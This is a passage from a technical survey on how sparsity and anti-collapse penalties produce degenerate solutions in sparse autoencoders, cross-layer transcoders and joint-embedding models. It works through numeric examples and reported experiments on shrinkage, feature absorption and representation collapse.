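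Weight decay instead shrinks the weights, which makes the minimum sharper and can destabilise training. Gradient descent is stable only while the learning rate η times the largest curvature is at most 2. If η = 0.01 and the curvature is 50 at a weight norm of 10, halving the norm to 5 quadruples the curvature to 200, which is the limit. Li and colleagues found that stronger weight decay caused more frequent spikes in the training loss of a 187-million-parameter transformer and of an image classifier. In small networks trained on MNIST, the spikes appeared with batch or layer normalisation but not without normalisation.

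## Lower sparsity penalties without better features

An SAE with unit-length decoder columns cannot lower its L1 penalty by rescaling. Training can still lower the penalty by underestimating every activation, which is an ordinary bias, or by learning features that are sparser but harder to interpret. The second outcome is a degenerate optimum if designers added the penalty to get interpretable features.

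### Shrinkage

Suppose one feature must reconstruct the number 2, and λ = 1. An activation of f gives the loss (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5. The loss there is 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect reconstruction. The penalty therefore makes the feature underestimate the number, which researchers call shrinkage. Shrinkage is the same ordinary trade-off as in the plane example with the fixed decoder, and a smaller λ reduces it.

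Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with a reconstruction bias γ, the number by which one would have to divide all reconstructions to minimise the squared error:

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

In the example, γ is 2.25/3 = 0.75, and dividing 1.5 by 0.75 recovers the 2. Comparing the lengths of inputs and reconstructions would not be enough, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input on average even when it is unbiased.

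The gated SAE applies L1 only to the gate, so nothing penalises the strength of an active feature. Its γ was close to 1 on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B. Standard SAEs had a γ below 1, which fell further as λ increased.

However, shrinkage explains only a small part of the gated SAE's better reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a standard SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each feature's activation. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the reconstruction gap, so the L1 penalty must also have led to worse directions. In another test, they discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to choose a few decoder columns for each input. With 10 columns per input, a standard decoder trained with about 100 active features reconstructed better than one trained with about 10, so the stronger sparsity penalty had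 produced a worse dictionary even for sparse use.

Better reconstruction did not clearly make the features easier to interpret. In a mostly blind study of 342 features from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, raters scored whether each feature had an explanation as 0 (no), 1 (maybe) or 2 (yes). Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average than non-gated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

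### Absorption

Some concepts imply others. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" by a unit vector g (for general) and "short" by a perpendicular unit vector p (for particular). Its activation is then g + p for "short" and g for other words that start with S.

An SAE with the columns g and p describes this the way a researcher would want. On "short", both features have activation 1, so L1 is 2 and L0 is 2. But the SAE could replace the column p with (g + p)/√2, which also has length 1. That feature reconstructs "short" by itself with an activation of 1.41, so L1 falls to 1.41 and L0 to 1. The encoder rows g − p and √2p produce exactly these activations, and every reconstruction is still perfect, but the feature for "starts with S" no longer activates on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named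 this "feature absorption".

The SAE can also reach this solution gradually. In the table, the particular feature takes over a growing share of g on the word "short".

| Share of g absorbed | General feature | Particular feature | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The L1 penalty falls all the way to the absorbed solution, so gradient descent has a downhill path to it. Unlike with shrinkage, lowering λ does not remove the incentive, because the reconstruction stays perfect and any positive λ favours absorption. Aligned training does not remove it either, because both encoder rows have an inner product of 1 with their own decoder columns. Strictly tied weights would rule out this solution, because an encoder row equal to g gives the same value for "short" as for other words with S.

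Absorption makes the code sparser, so it is a degenerate optimum only if the intended property is interpretability rather than sparsity itself. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) make the same distinction in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* when they call sparsity a proxy for interpretability. They also describe a related effect for concepts that often occur together without one implying the other. A single feature for "red triangle" uses fewer active units than separate features for the colour and the shape.

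Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with four known concepts, represented by perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions. One concept was present in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each. An SAE with four features and an L1 weight of only 0.00003 recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When one of the rare concepts appeared only together with the common one, its feature absorbed the common concept's direction, and the common concept's feature switched off on those inputs. The two independent concepts were unaffected.

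They then examined SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for the language model Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In one SAE, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", where feature 1085 activates instead. The column of feature 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) uses to detect an initial S. That is about a fifth of the value for feature 6510, but the activation of feature 1085 is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount along that direction. Removing feature 1085 hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues deleted the probe direction from its column, removing the feature no longer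 had a significant effect.

To count such cases, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the SAE's features for that letter. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of released ones and L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on smaller models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words for which several features share the absorption or the general feature stays weakly active.

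### Could the absorbing feature be right?

The preference that causes absorption also led L1 to the right code in the example of the two diagonals, where the point (1, 1) was a single pattern and one unit with an activation of 1.41 described it correctly. Using one unit for "short" is a mistake only if the language model really uses two concepts. Reconstruction error cannot show whether it does, because every activation in the example is either g or g + p, and a dictionary with the columns g and p fits these no better than one with g and (g + p)/√2. The model may store "short" as a single concept, spelling included. The SAE would then have found real structure, and the error would be in the label "starts with S" for feature 6510.

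The removal experiment is evidence against this reading. Gemma's ability to name the first letter of "short" depended on the component along the direction that also marks other words starting with S. The general direction therefore has its own function on this word, although the SAE's code doesn't show it. However, the experiment covers only one word in detail, and first letters are an unusually clear-cut concept.

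Changes in strength could provide further evidence, because a merged column fixes the ratio between two concepts and so cannot follow them when their strengths vary independently. Chanin and colleagues varied the common concept's strength in their artificial data. The SAE still absorbed the concept, but it kept the general feature weakly active as a correction. With both concepts at strength 1, the general feature activated at 0.22. When the common concept's strength dropped to 0.75, the feature switched off. A similar weak, variable activation in a real SAE would suggest that the absorbing feature combines two concepts.

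The objection is stronger for feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. One SAE for Gemma had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful. Absorption is worse for anyone who uses a feature as a detector, because the gaps in what it detects depend on which narrow features the SAE has learned, and a list of the feature's strongest examples does not show those gaps.

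### A penalty across samples

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both L1 and TopK favour splitting and absorption over separate features. Its argument for L1 generalises the table above to concepts of any strength. TopK has no penalty to lower, but full absorption frees one of the k places, which the SAE can use to represent something else. Partial absorption frees none, so the incentive under TopK is less gradual than under L1.

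The lemma supports a narrower claim about splitting than its wording suggests, because the L1 saving comes from merging a shared component with a specific one. When a feature splits into two that point the same way, as in the weight-decay example, there is no specific component to merge, so L1 stays the same.

Jin and colleagues trace the problem to penalties that treat each input separately. They add a term computed over a whole batch. They pair each feature with the one whose decoder column is most similar to its own, and add the L2 norms of the two features' activations over the batch. They then multiply this sum by the squared cosine between the columns, or by zero if the cosine is negative. In a batch of five words with S, one of which is "short", the numbers are as follows.

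| | L1 | Sum of norms | Squared cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 6 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |
| One third absorbed | 5.72 | 3.16 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Fully absorbed | 5.41 | 3.41 | 0.5 | 1.71 |

In this example, L1 is lowest with full absorption, and the product is lowest with separate features. The sum of norms alone would be lowest with one third absorbed, and the cosine factor moves the minimum to separate features. Jin and colleagues' guarantee concerns the sum of norms and holds only when the absorbed share is above a threshold, which is one third here. The threshold is lower when the general concept often occurs without the particular one. In their trained SAEs, the absorbed share was above the threshold for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs.

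They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, with 100 features active per input on average and five random seeds. They compared the new term with two earlier methods. OrtSAE penalises only the cosines between columns. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input using only its own features. All the methods built on BatchTopK. The last column measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the real activations, where 1 means no change.

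| Method | Absorption | Mean highest cosine | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| Cross-sample penalty | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |

The cross-sample penalty cut absorption by about two thirds without harming the predictions. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the error margins, so most of the benefit may come from keeping the columns apart. Every method had close to one split feature per letter, which left little splitting to reduce. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct concepts whose directions happen to be similar.

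Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but slightly lower fidelity. In the example, they help because a small dictionary might contain the general feature for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". Its squared error on the word "short" is then 1 if the general feature is active and 2 if it is inactive, so leaving it inactive increases the loss. Martin-Linares and Ling caution that Matryoshka SAEs still learn redundant features, which vary between training runs.

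### One dominant direction and many features

TopK and gated SAEs avoid shrinkage by leaving the strength of active features unpenalised. This adds a degree of freedom to training, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) identified in language models with a few extremely large activations. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, these outliers put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component, direction v.

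Suppose an activation vector is 10v. One feature with the column v can rebuild it with an activation of 10. Two features whose columns lie 60 degrees to either side of v can also rebuild it if each has an activation of 10, because their components along v add up to 10 and their components across v cancel. Both solutions have zero error under TopK if k is at least 2. There are infinitely many exact solutions, since the two columns can also lie at other angles and in any plane that contains v. An L1 penalty would distinguish the single feature from this pair, because the activations sum to 10 for the single feature and 20 for the pair.

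Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with unit-length columns and different random seeds. They ranked the features by how much the language model's prediction loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Cancellation helps explain why the top-ranked features looked so important. Removing one of the two features in the example leaves a squared error of 100, of which 75 is perpendicular to v, where the original vector had no component.

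The next experiment added a penalty to the TopK loss, equal to β times the sum of the activations. The table gives results for GPT-2 with five seeds. A feature is "partly aligned" if its squared cosine with v is between 0.01 and 0.3, and "matched" if some column in another run has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the feature's own column.

| β | Top 50 matched | Active features | Error outside v | Partly aligned | Of these, matched |
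|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 13.94% | 65 | 2.7% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 13.89% | 97 | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 13.87% | 461 | 63.3% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 13.87% | 1,307 | 71.7% |

With the penalty, the important features became almost fully reproducible, while sparsity and error hardly changed. The penalty increased the number of partly aligned features twentyfold rather than replacing them with a single one, but different runs now mostly agreed on them. The two-feature example explains why TopK allows more than one solution, but not why the penalised solution has so many partly aligned features.

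In another experiment, Delisle and Tan started one column along v and left it free to change. The typical number of partly aligned features fell from 65 to one, and 68% of the top 50 had a match. But the error outside v rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. Either the extra features helped reconstruction, or starting a column along v made training harder.

Gated SAEs were just as unstable on some models. On GPT-2, 11% of their 50 most important features had a match, compared with 99% on Llama 3.1 8B. Standard ReLU SAEs with L1 reached 95% to 100% on every model in this comparison. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of β = 0.3 on the gated SAE's final activations, its share on GPT-2 rose to 98%. With β = 0.1, the share rose to 89% when the penalty's gradient reached only the parameters that set the activation strengths, but was 10% when the gradient acted only through the shared encoder. The change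 that cured shrinkage had therefore removed a constraint that made the solution reproducible.

A dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the TopK SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside v unexplained. As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the component along v before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the matched share of the top 50 from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. It also reduced the error outside v in every model, by up to 34%. On inputs with extreme activations, the standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active features for the dominant direction in three of the models. Reproducibility across the whole dictionary hardly improved, so this direction is not the main reason most SAE features differ between runs.

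### Cross-layer transcoders

Researchers also use sparse features to trace how a language model computes its output. A transcoder takes the input of one of the model's feed-forward layers and predicts that layer's output from a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers, so the transcoder doesn't have to learn the same feature again at each layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that, with this design, the sparsity penalty rewards descriptions that leave out steps of the computation.

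The demonstration uses a hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without any active feature at the second layer. Eight features at the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The network itself needs its second-layer neuron to produce the answer, so the transcoder missed a real step of the computation. An ordinary transcoder for each layer did learn that step.

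The penalty favours this shortcut because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. A feature that adds a vector of length 1 at each of two layers has a joint length of 1.41, while two separate features have a total length of 2. With N layers, the lengths are √N and N. The same reduction favours absorption, except that here the merged items are successive steps.

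The evidence from real language models is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave different accounts of how the model predicts the word "sell" in the text of a common software licence. The per-layer transcoders found general features for lists of verbs, and changing these also altered the model's output on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer transcoder may have missed a single feature, or the model may rely on a lookup.

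One critic replied that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the small network on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that the test would be informative, but said two procedures can give the same output on every input and still differ, as two methods of multiplication do. That difference is what matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons or recalls.

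Another reply reports a test of one proposed remedy, summing the decoder lengths layer by layer so that the penalty for writing to two layers is 2 instead of 1.41. On a Qwen 3 model, this made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers, so the joint length is probably not the main cause. Because a tanh penalty levels off for strong features, it is still lower after the change for one strong feature (about λ, however many layers it writes to) than for two (about 2λ).

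## Constant and low-rank representations

An autoencoder cannot give every input the same code without a large reconstruction error. Joint-embedding training lacks this protection because it has no decoder. The network encodes two views of the same thing, such as two crops of a photograph with altered colours, and the task loss is low when the codes match. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the loss is low when one code can be predicted from the other. For example, the code of a robot's current camera image may be used to predict the code of the next image. Joint-embedding training needs no labels, and the code can leave out details that an autoencoder would have to reproduce.

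### Why unit length does not help

If z and z′ are the codes of two views, the task loss is

T = E‖z − z′‖²

Multiplying all codes by s multiplies T by s², so the encoder can lower T by shrinking them. Dividing each code by its length removes this option. If matching codes lie 10 degrees apart on the unit circle, T is 0.030 however large the encoder's raw output is. But an encoder that maps every image to (1, 0) still has a T of exactly zero, because fixing the length of each code does not force different images to have different codes.

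Adding a predictor does not prevent collapse to a constant, because the predictor can learn to output that constant. Many systems compute the target code with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives no gradient, but Huang (2026) notes in *MDN-VJEPA* that this alone is not guaranteed to prevent collapse.

The L1 and contractive penalties added a degenerate solution to a task loss that had ruled out constant codes. In joint-embedding training, the task loss already has a degenerate solution, which the penalty has to remove. The penalty fails if an uninformative code can still reach a low total loss.

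### Complete and dimensional collapse

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish complete collapse, in which all inputs have nearly the same code, from dimensional collapse, in which the codes lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Both are visible in the covariance matrix of the codes. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the units, and its other entries show how far pairs of units vary together. Its eigenvalues e_i are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. One measure of effective rank is the participation ratio

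(Σ_i e_i)² / Σ_i e_i²

It equals the number of dimensions if all eigenvalues are the same, and 1 if only one is nonzero. The table applies it to codes with two units.

| Codes | Variance of each unit | Covariance | Eigenvalues | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated units | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Correlated units | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.22 |
| One unit copies the other | 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 |
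| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | undefined |

The variances alone would not reveal the copied unit. Effective rank does not depend on scale, so uncorrelated codes shrunk to a thousandth of their size still have an effective rank of 2. This is reasonable, because a classifier that takes the codes as input can scale them back up.

### Contrastive repulsion

Contrastive methods push the codes of different inputs apart. For unit-length codes, the usual loss is

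−log [ exp(z · z′/τ) / Σ_k exp(z · z_k/τ) ]

The sum runs over the matching code z′ and the codes of other inputs, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. With 256 candidates and τ = 0.1, a constant code has a loss of log 256, or 5.55. If matching codes are identical, the loss is 3.49 when the 256 codes are evenly spaced around a circle and 0.01 when they are all perpendicular to each other. The loss therefore penalises both constant and low-rank codes.

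The drawback of contrastive methods is that good results often require many non-matching examples, from very large batches or a stored queue, as Huang (2026) notes in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. According to *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021), the contrastive method SimCLR reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a linear classifier trained on the codes from a fixed encoder. The same network trained with labels reached 76.5%.

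### VICReg and Barlow Twins

VICReg does without comparisons between individual inputs. It adds two penalties on the statistics of each batch of codes:

v = (1/d) Σ_j max(0, γ − √(Var(z_j) + ε))

c = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

Here d is the number of units, C is the covariance matrix, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001. The variance term v is a hinge that is positive while a unit's standard deviation is below about 1 and zero above that. The covariance term c penalises units that vary together. The full loss is 25 times the distance between matching codes, plus 25v and c for each view. Bardes and colleagues compute this loss on the output of an extra network that they discard after training, which carries its own risk.

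In the table of two-unit codes, the variance term v is 0.99 for the constant code and zero for the others. The covariance term is 0.64 for the correlated units, 1 for the copied unit and zero for the constant code. Each term therefore penalises a form of collapse that the other does not. In experiments with 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, the codes collapsed when neither term was used. The variance term alone gave an accuracy of 57.5%, and both terms together gave 68.6%. After 1,000 epochs, VICReg reached 73.2%.

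The square root in v matters when codes are already small. Multiplying every code by a multiplies the variance by a², so the slope of the variance with respect to a approaches zero as a does. The standard deviation has a constant slope, apart from the effect of ε. If the codes have unit variance before scaling, the slopes at a = 0.1 are 0.2 for the variance and nearly 1 for the standard deviation. Bardes and colleagues explain that a hinge on the variance would produce almost no gradient for nearly constant codes, which would then collapse.

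*Barlow Twins* (2021) is an earlier method with a similar aim. *BarlowRL* (2023), which applies it to reinforcement learning, writes the loss as

Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²

where C_ij is now the correlation between unit i in one view and unit j in the other. The diagonal part makes each unit agree across views, and the rest makes different units uncorrelated. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) contrasts this with VICReg, whose variance term looks at each view separately and serves only to prevent collapse. Correlations do not change when a unit shrinks, so shrinking gains nothing. The batch mean has to be subtracted first, since otherwise a constant code would have perfect correlations of 1 on the diagonal.

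Barlow Twins also reached 73.2% on ImageNet. When the two views went through networks with separate weights, its accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points in 100-epoch runs, compared with 2.1 for VICReg.

Both methods exclude constant codes and exact linear copies when their penalties are zero, but the penalties depend only on variances and correlations. Suppose one unit has a standard Gaussian value x and the other is x or −x with equal probability, so the codes lie on two crossing lines. Each unit has variance 1 and their covariance is zero, but the second adds only a sign to the information in the first.

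### SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun prove that two distributions can match in any finite number of moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and the variance) and still differ. They instead propose Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg), which compares the whole distribution of codes with an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction. They show that codes with this distribution minimise the worst-case error of simple classifiers and other predictors when the later task is not known in advance.

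SIGReg draws random unit vectors u and projects the N codes in a batch onto each, which gives N numbers per vector. It then compares them with a standard Gaussian through the characteristic function, an average of complex exponentials that determines a distribution completely:

SIGReg = average over u of N ∫ |φ_u(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where φ_u(t) = (1/N) Σ_n exp(it u · z_n)

The Epps–Pulley test for a Gaussian uses a weight w(t) that concentrates on small t. By a version of the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections onto all unit vectors match those of a Gaussian, the codes are Gaussian. The X-shaped code fails the test because half of its projections onto either diagonal are exactly zero. In one experiment, Balestriero and LeCun put this shape into two of 1,024 dimensions and used gradient descent on 100 codes to lower SIGReg. Ten random directions per step were enough to remove the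 X.

The total loss is (1 − λ)T + λ SIGReg, with a recommended λ of 0.05. A large image model trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet without a slowly updated target network or a predictor. Its architecture was much larger than VICReg's, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with VICReg's. Balestriero and LeCun also show that VICReg is a limiting case, in which the test checks only the mean and standard deviation of each projection. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) extends VICReg with a term that moves the codes closer to a Gaussian.

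### Why a positive weight is not enough

Balestriero and LeCun say that LeJEPA "eliminates collapse by construction". *UniJEPA* (2026) makes a similar claim for a related penalty and proves that the penalty excludes constant encoders. Its bound on the covariance requires a small error, so it applies to codes whose penalty is already low. A minimum of the total loss need not have a low penalty, because reducing the task loss may increase the penalty.

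A proposition in *Vision-Predictor-Action* states the condition for VICReg's terms. Let λ_v be the weight of the variance term. With a constant encoder, the prediction error and the covariance term are both zero, and the total loss is

λ_v(γ − √ε)

For λ_v = 25, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, this is 24.75. The constant encoder is therefore a global minimum unless another encoder and predictor reach a lower total loss. The proof assumes that the target encoder is identical to the trained one.

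A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose the code has 256 uncorrelated units, each with standard deviation a, and the best predictor misses a share D of each unit's variance. The prediction error sums over units, while the variance term averages over them, so the total loss is

256Da² + λ_v max(0, 1 − √(a² + 0.0001))

| λ_v | D | Loss at a = 0 | Loss at a = 1 | Best a | Loss at best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
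| 25 | 5% | 24.75 | 12.8 | 0.98 | 12.79 |
| 25 | 10% | 24.75 | 25.6 | 0.49 | 18.89 |
| 25 | 50% | 24.75 | 128 | 0.10 | 23.77 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.99 | 12.8 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.99 | 128 | 0 | 0.99 |

With λ_v = 25 and D = 10%, full-size codes have a higher loss than a constant code, but codes of half that size have a lower loss than either. With λ_v = 1 and D = 50%, the constant code has the lowest loss. An encoder could still avoid the constant code by finding features that are easier to predict, so the outcome depends on the data and the predictor as well as on λ_v. It also depends on width, because doubling the number of units doubles the prediction error but leaves the variance term the same. A given λ_v therefore does less to prevent collapse in a wider code.

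Small batches further raise the loss of spread-out codes. The robot system in *Vision-Predictor-Action* used 256 units and batches of 64. A covariance matrix computed from 64 codes has rank at most 63, so the variance and covariance terms for 256 units cannot both be zero. If every unit has variance 1, the covariance term is at least 3.06, about an eighth of the 24.75.

A penalty that grows without bound as the variance approaches zero avoids the threshold. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) uses −Σ_j log Var(z_j), which is infinite for constant codes, so any code with a finite loss is better, whatever the weight. If this penalty replaces the hinge in the model above, with weight μ, the best standard deviation is √(μ/D). For μ = 0.01 and D = 50%, this is 0.14, so the codes shrink but do not become constant.

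SIGReg's penalty on a constant code is finite, but in batches of ordinary size it is easily large enough to keep complete collapse from being a global minimum, provided that the encoder can produce roughly Gaussian codes. With the weighting in LeJEPA's implementation, a constant code has a SIGReg of at least 0.41N, whereas Gaussian samples average 1.06 for any N. At N = 256 and λ = 0.05, the constant code's total loss is therefore at least 5.2. For Gaussian codes, SIGReg adds about 0.05, and the task loss, which the implementation averages over units, would be below 1.5 even if matching views had unrelated codes. At N = 16, the constant code's total loss could be as low as 0.33, and Gaussian codes would then need a task loss below 0.29 to have a lower total.

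An anti-collapse term can also backfire because of how the code computes it. Huang describes a method that joins the codes of two views into one vector q and fits a Gaussian with covariance C, using the loss

½ qᵀC⁻¹q + ½ log det C

The left-hand term is meant to draw matching views together. But if C is computed from the same batch, the average of qᵀC⁻¹q equals the number of entries in q for any codes with an invertible covariance, so this term has no gradient. Huang calls this the "Mahalanobis Trace Trap". Only the log-determinant term remains, and halving all the codes lowers that term by 0.69 per entry, so minimising the loss favours shrinking the codes.

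### Low-rank codes that pass SIGReg

A regulariser that rules out a constant code does not necessarily rule out dimensional collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 codes, each with 64 units, to a random subspace and moved the codes within it to minimise SIGReg. A batch passed if its SIGReg was below the 95th percentile for true Gaussian batches. When the subspace had 48 dimensions, every batch passed, with a lower SIGReg than any of the 1,000 Gaussian batches. With 32 dimensions, 90% passed. When codes had 256 units, a batch could lack three quarters of its dimensions and still pass.

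The explanation is sampling noise. If codes fill r of d dimensions evenly, their variance along a random direction is 1 on average, but it differs between directions, with a spread of

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

measured as a variance. For d = 64 and r = 48, this is 0.010. Even for true Gaussian codes, the variance estimated from N samples fluctuates by about 2/N, which is 0.008 for 256 samples and 0.002 for 1,024. SIGReg did reject the 48-dimensional batches at N = 1,024. Using more random directions did not help, because neither number depends on how many there are.

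These batches are a worst case, because Das and Chaudhari optimised the codes directly and a trained encoder might never produce them. The X experiment was easier in this respect, because the codes could move in all dimensions. However, the effective rank of real LeJEPA encoders also stayed far below d throughout training.

The same 256 samples are enough to detect the missing dimensions from the angles between codes. For Gaussian codes with 64 units, the average squared cosine between two codes is 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. If the codes span only 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170, however they are arranged. Das and Chaudhari built a penalty from these angles and the lengths of the codes. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg, 81.0% with their penalty, and 80.0% when they added a term to make length and direction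 independent, as they are in an isotropic Gaussian.

The last result suggests that an exact Gaussian is too strict a target. The task loss is lower if ambiguous images, whose views point in different directions, have shorter codes. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one has a code of length 1 and the other a code of length 2. The task loss is proportional to the sum of squared length times disagreement, which is 0.8 if the more ambiguous image has the shorter code and 1.7 if it has the longer one. Das and Chaudhari also point out that the optimality proof for the Gaussian covers the worst case over all tasks, while natural tasks have structure. An effective rank below d therefore doesn't prove that a code is bad.

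### Spread-out codes without the wanted information

Suppose an encoder assigns a random Gaussian code to each training image and uses it for all of that image's views. T is zero, and SIGReg is as low as for any Gaussian sample. In a large dataset, the variances are close to 1 and the correlations close to 0, so the VICReg and Barlow Twins losses are also low. But the code is unrelated to what the image shows. This is the joint-embedding version of an autoencoder that numbers its training examples. Only the choice of views and the limits on what a network can memorise prevent this solution.

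A code can also vary smoothly and spread across many dimensions while holding very little information. Let t be a uniformly distributed angle shared by both views, such as the compass heading of a robot's camera. The 256 units √2 cos(kt) and √2 sin(kt), for k from 1 to 128, all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Their effective rank is 256, and the VICReg loss over the whole data distribution is zero, but they encode only t. *SJEPA* (2026) accordingly describes VICReg and Barlow Twins as practical surrogates for representation quality, not exact estimators of information.

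*UWM-JEPA* (2026) reports this failure in trained networks, comparing several predictors by fitting linear probes to codes from held-out data. One recurrent network failed mainly because its codes had low rank. A plain feed-forward network had codes of non-trivial rank, yet the probes recovered almost nothing from them. The training loss levelled off near the same non-zero value for collapsed and healthy encoders, so it could not be used to detect collapse. Balestriero and LeCun, by contrast, found a rank correlation of about 85% between LeJEPA's training loss and later accuracy. That figure comes from comparing only LeJEPA runs, so it does not carry over to other penalties.

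Text adds a difficulty because one context can have several continuations. If two equally likely continuations have the codes (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the prediction with the smallest squared error is (0, 0), which corresponds to neither. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* argues that SIGReg keeps the continuation codes spread out but leaves this averaging in place. It predicts that a text JEPA with SIGReg would have a healthy effective rank throughout training and still do much worse on later tasks than BERT, a standard language encoder. Nobody has reported that experiment.

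Some uses depend on the distances between codes as well as the information in them. The robot system in *Vision-Predictor-Action* treats the distance between the current code and the goal's code as a measure of progress. The paper notes that the variance term applies to a whole batch, so two physically different states can still have almost the same code.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, ask when the units of a code correspond to the separate hidden variables that produce the observations. They combine prediction with a term that rewards high entropy, a measure of how spread out the codes are. At an optimum that reaches the theoretical lower bound, the code keeps all the information in the hidden state about its transitions, but each unit may still mix several variables. Entropy alone cannot distinguish mixed units from separate ones. For example, if the codes follow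 an isotropic Gaussian, with position in one unit and speed in another, rotating the code by 45 degrees mixes the two variables but leaves the distribution unchanged.

Liu and colleagues prove that the units match the variables, up to their order and a rescaling of each, if the robot's actions change the transitions in enough different ways. The proof needs 2d + 1 suitable actions for d variables, so five for position and speed. Mixing is not a defect if the units feed a linear classifier, which can undo a rotation, but it is one if a researcher reads them one at a time.

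## Penalties satisfied only where they are measured

Designers often apply a penalty to something other than the code that later stages use, such as the output of an extra layer, a noisy copy of the code, or the accuracy of one classifier. Training can then satisfy the penalty while the code keeps the fault that the penalty was meant to remove.

Let h be the code and g the mapping from the code to the penalty's input, so that the penalty is R(g(h)). If a change in h leaves g(h) the same, the penalty has zero slope along that change, and increasing its coefficient λ has no effect. Weight decay before batch normalisation is the reverse case, because rescaling the weights changes the penalty but not the task loss.

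### Encoders behind a normalised projector

A world model predicts how a robot's surroundings will change after an action. Sun and colleagues studied two joint-embedding world models, LeWorldModel and INTACT, on four control tasks such as pushing a block into position. The encoder produces a code of 192 numbers. The projector, a small network with batch normalisation, maps this code to another vector of the same size, and the anti-collapse penalty acts on that vector.

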